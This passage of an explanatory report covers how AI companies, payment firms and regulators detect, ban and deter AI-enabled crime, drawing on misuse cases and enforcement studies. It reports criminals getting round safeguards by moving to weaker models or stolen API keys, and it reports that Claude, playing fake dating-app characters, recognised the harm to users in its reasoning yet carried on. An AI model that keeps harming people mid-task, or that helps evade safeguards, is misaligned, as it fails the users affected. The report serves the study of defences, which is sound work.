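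This design protects users much better from companies than from the state. Both agencies belong to the same government, and nothing technical stops an official with power over both from identifying someone improperly. The system doesn't notify people when they are identified. Each agency may log its own part of a trace, but no watchdog can currently combine the two logs, because anyone who did so would hold both halves of the secret. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person. He and colleagues acknowledge all this and conclude that the design is defensible only where courts actually constrain the authorities. They decline to judge whether China meets that condition.

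Victims are also at a disadvantage, because they can't find out who owns the agent that cheated them without persuading the authorities to start a trace. Registration is voluntary, so a gang could stay out of the system. He and his colleagues wrote before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so they have no figures on its use.

They compare their design with two alternatives. The European Union's digital identity wallet lets users decide what to reveal each time, which protects them from the state but also lets criminals reveal nothing. A cryptographic scheme could divide the power to identify someone among several key holders, so that, for example, at least three of five would have to agree. They concede that this would resist abuse better than their own design. But it would be harder to run, and a legitimate trace would fail if too few key holders took part. The government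 would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

Canary tracing works without a register. The search takes place inside the AI company, and the police learn nothing about customers who don't match. But the company has to keep records that link every customer's sessions to an account, and the same method that finds an extortionist's agent could find one that a journalist uses to contact sources. Chocron and colleagues would allow only authorised bodies to make requests, and would require a record of each request and a review before anyone acts on a match. An AI company with customers in many countries would still have to decide which governments' requests to accept.

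## How well do AI companies find and remove criminal customers?

AI companies find criminals among their customers, but sometimes only weeks after the crimes began. A ban after three weeks can cut short a long series of extortions, but it comes too late for Kendall, who has 24 hours to pay. Outsiders also can't tell how many criminals the companies miss, because the companies can report only the ones they find.

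### From a warning to a ban

Enforcement often begins when a classifier flags a customer's request or the model's answer. The company can then look for linked accounts, such as those using the same internet address. Investigators work out who is behind the accounts and what they are doing. If the company bans the accounts, it may also share its findings with the authorities and other firms.

A case from May 2026 went through all these steps. A classifier at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application for a project to alter how the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. With a refusal alone, the case would have ended there, but the application mentioned a military research institute, so investigators looked further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned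 the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the users' locations, and told governments and other AI companies. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

An investigation can also start with information from outside the company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says that public reporting first alerted the company to accounts that North Koreans were using to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences. In both cases the company's own monitoring had apparently not been enough.

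### Patterns that a single agent can't see

A provider can compare thousands of conversations, while an agent usually sees only its own. Anthropic found a China-based company running more than 20 dating apps that promised users real people. Claude was playing over 4,700 invented characters, who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. Users paid to keep messaging after using up an allowance. The company hired real people to make video calls, which made the apps look authentic.

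Any one conversation looked like ordinary role-play. Claude had been told to play a character, and it couldn't see that the user was paying to talk to someone who didn't exist. The pattern was much clearer across the accounts, which produced about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 500 for each invented person. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, including some where a user mentioned a serious illness, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning but carried on. A refusal at that point would have protected those users sooner than the ban did.

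Criminals also reveal themselves when they use AI for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Cambodian operation that posed as a dating agency and was probably defrauding hundreds of Indonesian men a month. Its staff used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much more money they could get from each victim. Some users identified themselves as scam workers, for example by giving their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. An agent has little reason to refuse a tax question, but an investigator can use the stated occupation as a clue.

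Providers also can't see everything their customers do. Some business customers use services that don't retain their conversations, which protects trade secrets but leaves investigators with little to read. The platform for virologists used such a service to hide what its users were asking. The dating company divided its work among several AI providers, so none of them could see the whole operation from its own records.

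### What criminals did before the ban

Anthropic published its most detailed account of misuse on 10 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The account covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they may be worse than typical misuse.

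Some of the most damaging crimes involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they gained access to systems holding tens of millions of passenger records.

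They also stole API keys, which work like passwords that let a company's software use an AI model at the company's expense. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the group but doesn't explain how it detected them.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. One theft yielded about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions. The activist then built a search service that let anyone look up people connected with the targeted political movement. Anthropic doesn't say how it found this campaign either.

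Criminals who use stolen API keys are much harder to spot, because their requests arrive mixed with those of a real business that pays its bills. An identity check at sign-up wouldn't catch them, since the company would have checked the account's owner.

The activist and the ShinyHunters affiliates had weeks to work, but a serious crime may take only hours. One ShinyHunters breach went from first access to bulk theft within hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports on Google research into attackers whose AI agents planned, built and carried out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. A human investigator who opened the case the next morning would be too late, so only an automatic block or a refusal by the agent could reliably act in time.

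Automatic blocks work best against crimes that the company already recognises. In the Claude Code extortion case described earlier, the criminal had attacked at least 17 organisations in about a month before Anthropic began developing a classifier for that type of activity.

Companies have more time to catch a scheme that needs long preparation. An influence campaign has to create fake people and articles before it can mislead anybody, and Anthropic disrupted several before they found an audience. This is evidence that platform enforcement can prevent harm, but it is weakened by the fact that many such campaigns attract little attention even when nobody stops them.

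Suppose the extortionists who targeted Kendall threaten one teenager a day. Banning them after two days instead of three weeks would cut the number of victims from 21 to two, but it would spare Kendall only if he wasn't one of the first two.

### What 832 banned accounts can show

Individual cases reveal little about trends, so Anthropic's investigators also analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). They summarised what each user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which produced 13,873 observations.

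They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Many traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so someone who wrote working malware but had no known victim would score zero. Adding the factors gives that person a score above zero. The score measures how much concern a case deserves and doesn't estimate the damage or the chance that an attack would succeed.

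The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. The riskiest users were more likely to use Claude inside a network they had already entered. Of the 832 users, 54 used it to move from one computer to another in a victim's network. Their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. A user's technical skill and the number of techniques they used were both weak guides to risk.

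Guru and colleagues suggest that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Better detection could in principle account for all of it. For example, a company might have 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk criminal customers in each half of the year. In the first half, it catches 400 of the low-risk group and 200 of the higher-risk group, so a third of those it catches are higher-risk. In the second half, it again catches 400 of the low-risk group, but a new classifier helps it catch 510 of the higher-risk group. Higher-risk criminals now make up 56 percent of those it catches, although the criminals haven't changed.

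The real increase probably has more than one cause, since users also began asking for more help with live attacks. But the study covers only banned accounts, so it leaves out criminals who were never caught. If skilled criminals are better at hiding, the study will understate how many of them there are.

The 832 accounts aren't a random sample of bans, either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) calls them a subset of the total, and Guru and colleagues picked accounts with enough detail to analyse. An account that the company banned after one suspicious request would have left little to study, so the sample may leave out many of the company's quickest successes as well as its failures.

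### Reports from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's reports have the same limits. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024. Nobody can calculate a success rate from that count without knowing how many networks OpenAI missed.

Estimates of harm are also uncertain. The Cambodian network that WhatsApp helped OpenAI find ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members posed as police officers to collect invented fines. Judging by the scammers' messages, the network may have contacted hundreds of people. Some messages mentioned victims losing thousands of dollars. OpenAI couldn't verify what the scammers wrote, and the full losses are unknown. Scammers may exaggerate their takings to impress a boss, and victims who never report a scam won't be counted.

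Google may have stopped one large attack before it began. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who planned to exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular tool for managing computer systems. Google believes an AI model helped them find the flaw. The company worked with the tool's maker to disclose it and disrupt the plan. However, Google doesn't think the criminals used its own model, Gemini, so this success came from its wider security work and not from monitoring its AI customers.

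In another case from Google's research, SecurityBrief US reports, an intruder got into a victim's cloud account and switched on AI services, so the victim became an AI customer without knowing it. Google disrupted several of the campaigns it investigated by disabling accounts and other assets.

### What happens after a ban?

A banned criminal can open another account, go to another provider or give up. Companies have better evidence about new accounts than about the other two outcomes, because they sometimes recognise a returning customer.

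The operator of the platform for virologists returned within days of the ban, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using two pools of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and of quickly moving its traffic to one pool when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the other. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise reports that an influence operation, probably from Russia, returned.

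Some users prepare for a ban. Google Threat Intelligence Group found hackers experimenting with software that automatically registers new accounts. Others pooled accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban by one company would remove only some of their accounts. This is one reason for companies to share what they find. Anthropic now tries to connect suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them, because banning accounts one at a time leaves the organisation free to replace them.

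Moving to another model may be even easier than returning. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. According to OpenAI, the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. The virologists' platform was built to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Zhipu, another Chinese company that Anthropic accuses of copying, switched from Claude Fable to an older Claude model and a rival American one because their safeguards were weaker.

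A ban also leaves criminals with what they have already made. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, and The Next Web reports that banning the account didn't affect the system, which ran on local models. Similarly, Kendall's extortionists could keep his fake images after losing the account that helped them plan the crime.

Even when criminals return, a ban may reduce how much crime they commit. Suppose an account lasts 20 days before the company bans it, and the gang needs two days to replace it. The gang can work 91 percent of the time. If the company finds each account in two days, the gang can work only half the time. The same is true if detection still takes 20 days but replacement also takes 20, perhaps because of stricter checks on new accounts. Either change would disrupt a scam that needs constant messaging more than a gang that wants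 one payment from Kendall.

Nobody knows how many criminals stop after a company bans them. The company can't distinguish a former customer who has given up crime from one who has moved to a competitor or returned with a better disguise. The published cases probably make bans look less effective than they are, because investigators are more likely to write about criminals who return than about those who quit. But the cases also omit everyone who returned without getting caught.

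### Wrongful bans and appeals

A mistaken ban can harm an honest customer more than a mistaken refusal, because it can block every task they use the service for instead of only one. If a company with 100 million customers wrongly banned one in 100,000, it would lock out 1,000 innocent people. A small business whose software depends on the model could go days without income.

Stolen API keys can lead an AI company to ban an innocent customer. When a thief uses a business's key, the criminal requests come from that business's account. The AI company has to stop the requests, but it can often do so by cancelling the key and warning the business. Banning the business would punish the victim, and the thief could switch to another stolen key.

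Researchers also risk being mistaken for criminals, because their work can look like preparation for a crime. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company can ban users for connecting from a country it doesn't serve, even if their research is harmless, so such a ban is weak evidence that it has caught a criminal. Guru and colleagues describe a verification programme that lets computer security defenders continue work that a classifier might otherwise block.

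Guilt can be hard to judge even when the crime is clear. OpenAI found signs that some people in the Cambodian network were victims of human trafficking, including messages about debts, detention and attempts to escape. Banning their accounts was still a reasonable way to protect the people they were defrauding. But if a company gives the police a list of account holders, it should also pass on any evidence of coercion.

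An appeal lets a banned customer supply facts that the company's systems didn't have, such as a contract to test a client's network. To do this well, the customer needs to know what they are accused of, but if the company explains exactly which signals led to the ban, criminals can learn to avoid them. The company could instead name the general type of activity and its date, and have someone who wasn't involved in the original decision review the customer's response.

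Speed also matters, because a hospital that relies on an agent can't wait a week for a decision, as a student perhaps can. When the danger is less urgent, the company could restrict the account or ask for identification before banning it. It would have less reason to wait if it had good evidence that someone was extorting a child.

Counting successful appeals would give only a rough idea of how many bans are wrong, because some innocent people won't bother to appeal when another provider may accept them the same day, and some guilty people will appeal with a convincing story. A company could get a better estimate by having independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody challenged.

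### The figures that are missing

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish what share of criminal customers they detect, how long a criminal typically uses their services before being banned, or how many banned customers return. Without these figures, a government can't judge whether the companies' enforcement is good enough to justify letting agents obey illegal orders.

The detection rate is the hardest to measure, because the company would have to know about the criminals it missed. Outside tips could help the company estimate it. If banks, police and other platforms reported 50 criminal accounts in a year, and the company had already flagged 20 of them, that would suggest a detection rate of about 40 percent. The estimate would be too high if outsiders mostly notice careless criminals, whom the company also finds easily. The company could check the estimate by hiring testers to open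 ordinary accounts and act out crimes against invented victims.

Time to ban should be easier to measure, at least for the criminals a company catches, because its records normally contain the dates of the first harmful request and the ban. But an average could hide a few month-long campaigns among hundreds of instant bans for crude requests. Companies would do better to publish separate figures for different crimes, along with the number of known victims before each ban.

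A company's published return rate would depend on how well it recognises banned people under new names. If it banned 1,000 criminals and later identified 200 of them on new accounts, the true return rate would be at least 20 percent and could be far higher. Better detection would raise the published rate even if no more criminals returned.

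## Can payment firms, hosts and domain registrars stop AI-enabled crime?

Payment firms can seriously disrupt crimes that need a steady flow of card or bank payments, because a criminal who loses a bank may take weeks to find another. Web hosts and domain registrars have less power, because criminals can replace a host or domain name in minutes for a few dollars. Kendall's extortionists had no website and took payment in cryptocurrency, so the exchange that held his coins was the only intermediary well placed to help him.

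### When should an intermediary have to stop a crime?

Legal scholars have long debated when to punish "gatekeepers", people who didn't commit a wrong but could have prevented it, such as an accountant whose client commits fraud. The standard answer, from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), is that liability makes sense when four conditions hold: (1) ordinary penalties fail to deter serious wrongdoing, (2) gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it, (3) they can block it reliably even if the wrongdoer looks for another provider, and (4) the law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

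Ordinary penalties often fail against online extortion because offenders hide their names or live where the police can't reach them. Penalties work better against someone who harasses a former partner from a personal account. There is less reason to make a bank or web host responsible for stopping a person the police can easily find.

Some gatekeepers already have a reason to turn criminals away. A bank that processes card payments for a shop may have to cover refunds if the shop disappears, so it tries to avoid shops that cheat their customers. It has much less reason to avoid a shop that sells fake watches to customers who are happy with them. Hosts and registrars usually collect a fee and bear none of the victims' losses. Suppose a registrar makes $2 from each customer, and a $5 check would prevent an average of $20 in harm to strangers. The registrar would lose money by checking, but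 if the law made it pay for half of that harm, the $5 check would save it $10.

Blocking is only reliable if the criminal can't switch to another provider. An AI agent that loses a domain name can register another with a different company, perhaps before the first company has finished processing the takedown. But it can't switch exchanges as easily once one holds the victim's money.

How hard it is to detect crime depends on what the gatekeeper can see. A registrar sees little more than a name and a payment. An exchange can see that a 16-year-old is suddenly sending $90,000 to an unfamiliar address, which is a good reason to ask questions, but it can't see the threat behind the payment. A public website is much easier to investigate, because anyone can visit it and try to buy something.

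For this reason, gatekeepers may do more against people who sell criminal agents than against people who use them. A business that rented out such agents would need a website customers could find and a way to collect payment. Sellers of spam-advertised drugs and of cyberattacks had the same needs, and researchers have measured what happened when those sellers lost their websites or banks.

### The banks behind spam

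In October 2010 a network of hijacked computers sent an email advertising Viagra. Its link used a domain name registered in Russia and led to a web server in Brazil. A payment page hosted in Turkey took the order, a bank in Azerbaijan collected the money, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai, India.

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced thousands of the chains of services behind spam-advertised sales to find out where they were easiest to break. Over three months they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam and visited the sites, focusing on those that sold drugs, counterfeit luxury goods and pirated software. They also placed more than 100 orders. Card records for 76 of these purchases showed that only 13 banks had handled the payments. When the researchers weighted the sites by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled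 the payments for over 95 percent of the goods.

A supplier with a large share of the market can still be a poor target if its customers can easily replace it. One Russian registrar had sold spammers almost 40 percent of their domain names, but they could easily switch to another. Levchenko and colleagues therefore considered both the cost of replacing a lost service and the sales lost in the meantime.

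| What the sellers needed | Alternatives in 2010 | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web host | Thousands of companies and millions of hacked computers | From about $30 a month for a host that ignored complaints |
| Bank for card payments | Few banks willing to take such customers | Setup fees and a delay of days or weeks |

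The researchers proposed that American banks refuse to pay blacklisted banks for certain kinds of online purchase. Investigators could update the blacklist with a modest number of test purchases, and could add a bank faster than a seller could find a new one. Pressuring the sellers' banks directly would be slower, and the sales might be legal where those banks operated. The researchers expected political difficulties, but noted that American card issuers had already blocked some payments to gambling sites.

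### What happened when the payments stopped

Card companies and brand owners soon tried something similar. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and raised its fines. A brand owner could buy a counterfeit of its own product and report the purchase to the card network. The network would identify the seller's bank and tell it to deal with the account or face a fine.

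McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 25 drug-selling networks and 15 software-selling networks through this campaign. They made 429 bank-authorised purchases over about two years and obtained records of which merchant accounts had drawn complaints. An account that drew a complaint nearly always disappeared within 30 days.

The sellers often stayed in business after losing an account. They moved to a new bank in 69 percent of cases when the account had drawn a complaint, compared with 45 percent when it had not. The share of cases in which the researchers could buy nothing more from the seller was almost the same, at 21 percent with a complaint and 18 percent without. Moving was still expensive, because banks commonly held back 10 percent of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller forced out could lose that money, sometimes more than $1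 million.

The exception was pirated software, where purchases stopped after 38 percent of the accounts that drew complaints and 18 percent of the others. These percentages come from only 16 accounts with complaints and 44 without, but messages among the sellers also suggest that complaints had an effect. One network told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing while it looked for a new bank, and a participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all such networks had shut. A large software company had complained about every network and then about each new account they opened. A Latvian bank that several of the networks used also failed at about the same time, for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not have been the only cause of the closures.

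Drug sellers faced a less thorough campaign and adapted in several ways. Some phoned new customers or asked for photo ID to screen out investigators, the same kind of check that AI companies now use to screen out criminals. This also drove away genuine buyers, and an advertiser for one network said only about a tenth of his orders were going through. Other sellers dropped the products of whichever company was complaining, or disguised what they sold. In 2010 nearly 90 percent of drug purchases carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 close to 70 percent carried a false one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a Spanish car rental agency.

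McCoy and colleagues conclude that occasional complaints raise a seller's costs, while closing a market takes good intelligence on all the sellers and relentless follow-up. The same methods could be used against a business that rents out criminal AI agents and takes card payments. But the software company had a strong commercial reason to keep complaining, and it is less clear who would do so for people like Kendall.

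### How long does a website seizure last?

Selling denial-of-service attacks may be the closest existing business to renting out criminal AI agents. These attacks knock a website or a home internet connection offline by flooding it with traffic. A customer with no technical skill can subscribe for a few dollars a month. Teenagers have used these services to disrupt online school exams and to disconnect opponents from online games.

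In December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 of the largest sellers of denial-of-service attacks, about half of the sellers then operating, and British and American authorities arrested several alleged operators. The FBI seized 13 more names in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) worked with the police and measured the results using records of attacks from researchers, a security company and the sellers.

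The first wave of seizures cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 percent, but for no more than about six weeks. Even a 40 percent cut lasting the full six weeks would have prevented less than 5 percent of a year's attacks, and that may overstate the effect, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The second wave had little measurable effect.

The sellers came back quickly. Over half of the sites in the first wave returned, typically within a day, as did all of those in the second wave, typically within two days. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that three days after an earlier FBI operation in December 2018, one seller had a new address among the world's million most popular sites. The seller had registered the name in June and kept it in reserve, and customers' old passwords still worked.

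Customers were slower to return. The reopened sites in the first wave got 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the originals. About three-quarters of the internet addresses used to visit seized sites were used to visit only one of them, so many customers may have known only one seller. Vu and colleagues also found signs that repeated police action made users feel less safe and persuaded some operators to quit. Before the first seizures, Britain's National Crime Agency had set up fake attack services that warned people who tried to register that they were breaking the law. They had about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest soon faded.

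Advertising may have been better value for money. In 2017 and 2018 the agency spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning British users that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere grew, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped. Such warnings probably work best on curious teenagers, who are also the people an AI agent's refusal would most easily put off.

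Payment firms have also put pressure on these sellers. PayPal closed many of their accounts in 2017, which reduced their income and pushed them towards cryptocurrency. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that cutting off payments could limit the sellers' activities and make it riskier for them to accept money. But the market was still large enough in 2022 for the FBI to seize 48 sellers' domains.

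### Making banks pay for fraud

Britain has tested gatekeeper liability on a national scale. Since October 2024 banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most customers whom a fraudster tricks into sending money by bank transfer. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half, up to a total of £85,000 per claim. Previously, the receiving bank generally paid nothing, so it had little reason to care whether a new customer was a fraudster.

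In the 18 months to March 2026, firms repaid £316 million, or 88 percent of the losses within the scheme, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They rejected claims for customer carelessness in only 3 percent of cases.

Repaying a victim doesn't take the money back from the criminal, so it matters more whether the banks prevented any fraud. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, estimates that losses in the scheme's first year were 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million. The number of fraudulent payments fell from about 40,000 a month to 35,000.

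The scheme covered the whole country at once, so there was no comparison group. The evaluators looked at which firms had improved most. The five that had received the most fraud relative to their size cut it by between 52 and 94 percent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 percent. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so part of this difference might have appeared without the scheme. But the firms said the new liability had led them to add or speed up controls such as payment holds and closer monitoring of incoming money.

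UK Finance, the banks' trade body, objects that the evaluation misses frauds that victims are slow to notice. It says romance scam victims make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. Its own figures show fraud claims rising in 2025. Frontier Economics replies that those figures count claims when banks close them, so many of the frauds happened before the scheme began. Both points are reasonable, and they mean nobody yet knows how the scheme affected long-running scams.

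Some criminals may have switched to international payments or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, which the scheme doesn't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, reported losses from international scams of this kind rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through exchanges rose from roughly £59 million to £153 million. The cryptocurrency losses were already growing before the scheme began, so it can't have caused all of the increase.

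Whether the scheme was worth its cost depends heavily on displacement. The evaluators estimate that it cost firms between £44 million and £56 million a year in extra staff, technology and administration, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the scheme caused the whole rise in international fraud, and also prevented some long-running scams that have not yet been discovered, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The evaluators still think it did more good than harm, because AI would probably have made fraud worse without it.

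The common worry that such schemes would make customers careless, or lead them to invent frauds to claim the money, has not come true so far. Banks rejected only 0.5 percent of claims by value as false, though some suspect more false claims than they can prove. A survey in January 2025 found that only 24 percent of consumers knew the scheme existed, so most people had no reason to change their behaviour.

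Kendall would probably get nothing from a scheme like this. He paid in cryptocurrency, and nobody deceived him about what the payment was for.

### Duties in Australia, Europe and the United States

Australia gives gatekeepers broader duties than Britain does but doesn't make them reimburse victims automatically. Its parliament passed the Scams Prevention Framework in February 2025, intending to apply it first to banks, telephone companies and some digital platforms. Once the government designates an industry, companies in it must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and can face large fines if they don't. Victims can seek compensation, but they have to show that a company failed in these duties, whereas British victims usually have to show only that the fraud happened. The Australian framework extends to the social networks where scams often start. The British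 scheme doesn't, and some of the people interviewed for its evaluation complained about that.

The European Union has moved towards a mixture of the two. In November 2025, negotiators for its parliament and member states reached a provisional deal on new payment rules. A bank would have to refund customers tricked by someone impersonating it, and an online platform that knew about the fraudulent content and left it up could have to repay the bank.

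American law requires much less of gatekeepers. Federal rules generally make banks refund transfers a customer didn't authorise, but not those a fraudster talked the customer into making. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites and hosts from most lawsuits over what other people post, though not from federal criminal charges.

The Supreme Court has also made it hard to hold a company responsible for what its customers do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had helped Islamic State by letting it use their services. The court ruled unanimously that offering the same service to everyone, and failing to remove some bad users, was not enough to make the companies liable. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), it ruled that an internet provider did not become liable for its customers' music piracy just by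 continuing to serve them after learning of it. A host that rented a server to an extortionist's agent could make a similar argument, but its case would be much weaker if it had designed or advertised its service for crime.

These rulings leave Congress free to create new duties. Until it does, American gatekeepers will act mainly when a court orders a seizure or when they have their own reasons to, as Visa did when brand owners complained.

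### What do agents change?

After a takedown, agents speed up the criminal's work more than the gatekeeper's. An agent can detect when its website goes down, buy a new domain name, copy the site across and tell the customers, all without human help. It can't make a bank check a new business faster, but it could apply to 50 banks at once and keep several accounts in reserve. Some of the drug sellers in the spam studies already kept accounts at several banks, but doing so took time and money that agents could save.

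AI agents may also make customers more persistent. Seizures hurt the sellers of denial-of-service attacks partly because many customers didn't follow them to a new address. At one seized site, software that probably belonged to a reseller kept requesting attacks for weeks after the seizure. An AI agent doing the same job would be more likely to notice the failure and look for another seller, so seized sites would lose less of their business.

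AI agents can also move stolen money faster. British bank transfers arrive almost at once, and fraudsters often pass the money through several accounts to make it harder to recover. If an agent moved it every 30 seconds, a bank that took ten minutes to react would be 20 accounts behind. This makes it more important to stop the payment before it leaves the victim's account.

Large numbers of tiny thefts create a different problem. A bank has no commercial reason to pay an employee £5 to investigate a £3 payment. A human fraudster wouldn't bother with a £3 theft either, but an agent could attempt a million such thefts. Automated screening could catch the pattern if the payments all went to the same few accounts. The number of fraudulent British payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mostly in small amounts, though the evaluation doesn't attribute this to agents.

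Cryptocurrency most weakens payment firms' ability to stop crime when the victim can't choose how to pay. Some of the software sellers who lost their banks around 2012 tried Bitcoin and, by all accounts, failed, because customers who wanted cheap software could easily buy it elsewhere. An extortionist's victim has no such alternative, and an AI agent can collect coins without an account at any regulated firm. The remaining gatekeepers are the exchanges where people turn coins into ordinary money, and a gang that can spend its coins directly may not need them.

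### Whose agent is it?

Banks look for fraud partly by noticing when a customer behaves strangely. An honest customer's AI agent may well behave strangely too, and could look exactly like a thief's agent using a stolen password. For example, the honest customer's agent might log in at 3 a.m. from a data centre, compare 40 energy suppliers in a minute and pay one the customer has never used.

The bank would need to know who had authorised the agent and what it had permission to do. Blycha and colleagues explain that current technical standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to grant the permission. They argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, which a bank could do by requiring an agent identifier.

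Regulated finance already limits access for most outside agents. According to Gong, an agent can't be a party to a transaction until it has gone through account opening, identity checks and decisions about who would be liable. A customer can get round this by giving the agent their own password, but then the bank can't tell the agent from the customer or from a thief.

Blocking every outside agent would be simple and would stop some thefts, but it would also turn away honest customers. Suppose 5,000 agents try to use a bank's accounts each day, and 20 of them belong to thieves. A complete block would stop those 20 along with the 4,980 working for honest customers, some of whom would switch to another bank. The bank could instead let agents check balances and pay existing bills, but ask the customer to approve any new recipient on a phone the bank already recognises. This would stop a thief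 who had only the password, but not a fraudster who had persuaded the customer to pay, so the bank would still need to hold unusual payments.

### When gatekeepers block too much

A gatekeeper that has to pay for fraud, but pays nothing when it turns away an honest customer, will tend to block too much. Wrongly stopping a payment usually does much less harm than wrongly closing an account. Suppose a bank holds 50,000 suspicious payments a month, and 700 of them turn out to be frauds averaging £1,000. The holds save £700,000, or £14 per payment held, so they are worthwhile if the delay costs an honest customer less than that on average. If the bank closed the customers' accounts instead, 49,300 honest people could lose the account their wages are paid into.

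The British evaluation found that stronger controls had caused some extra delays, but it found limited evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses. It couldn't measure some costs, including trouble getting banking services. This is a large omission because someone no bank will accept may be much worse off than someone who waits a day for a payment.

Gatekeepers also make decisions that courts would otherwise make, often with less evidence and no hearing. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) accepts that enlisting companies to police other businesses can help regulators who are short of resources, but warns that a badly designed system creates "unaccountable authority". In the card companies' campaign against counterfeit goods, for example, a legitimate shop that lost its merchant account by mistake could lose most of its sales within a month and might have to persuade a competitor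 to withdraw the complaint. An appeal would reduce this risk, as it would for a banned AI account, though warning a criminal before closing a bank account could give them time to move the money.

Blocking a payment can hurt the victim. If the exchange had delayed Kendall's transfer past the gang's 24-hour deadline, the gang might have sent out the images. The delay might also have given someone at the exchange time to call him, explain that this is a common crime and put him in touch with the police. Future victims would gain more, because blocking enough payments would make the extortion unprofitable. In the earlier example, a gang with an 8 percent chance of losing the equivalent of $1 million has an expected loss of $80,000, which is less than the $90,000 payment. If exchanges blocked one such payment in five, the gang's expected takings would fall to $72,000, which is less than its expected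 loss.

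## What controls remain for open-weight, self-hosted and offshore agents?

A criminal who downloads a model and runs it privately escapes every control that depends on an AI company. The police can still look for the person, and an exchange can still hold a suspicious payment. The best downloadable models are only a few months behind the best rented ones, and Kendall's extortionists didn't need the latest model.

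### What disappears with the provider

An AI company that rents a model to a gang can check the gang's account, search its messages and withdraw its access. It can't do any of this when the gang runs the model on its own computer. It also can't repair a safeguard after somebody finds a way round it, or recall the copies people have made. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a company that releases a model's weights gives up these options permanently.

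Refusal doesn't reliably survive either, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to comply. Some open-weight models refuse so little that criminals may not need to retrain them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated tests of GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. This research comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and accuses it (under its other name, Zhipu) of copying Claude. But the US government's testing centre, CAISI, had already found that the safeguards on the previous version, GLM-5.2, didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks.

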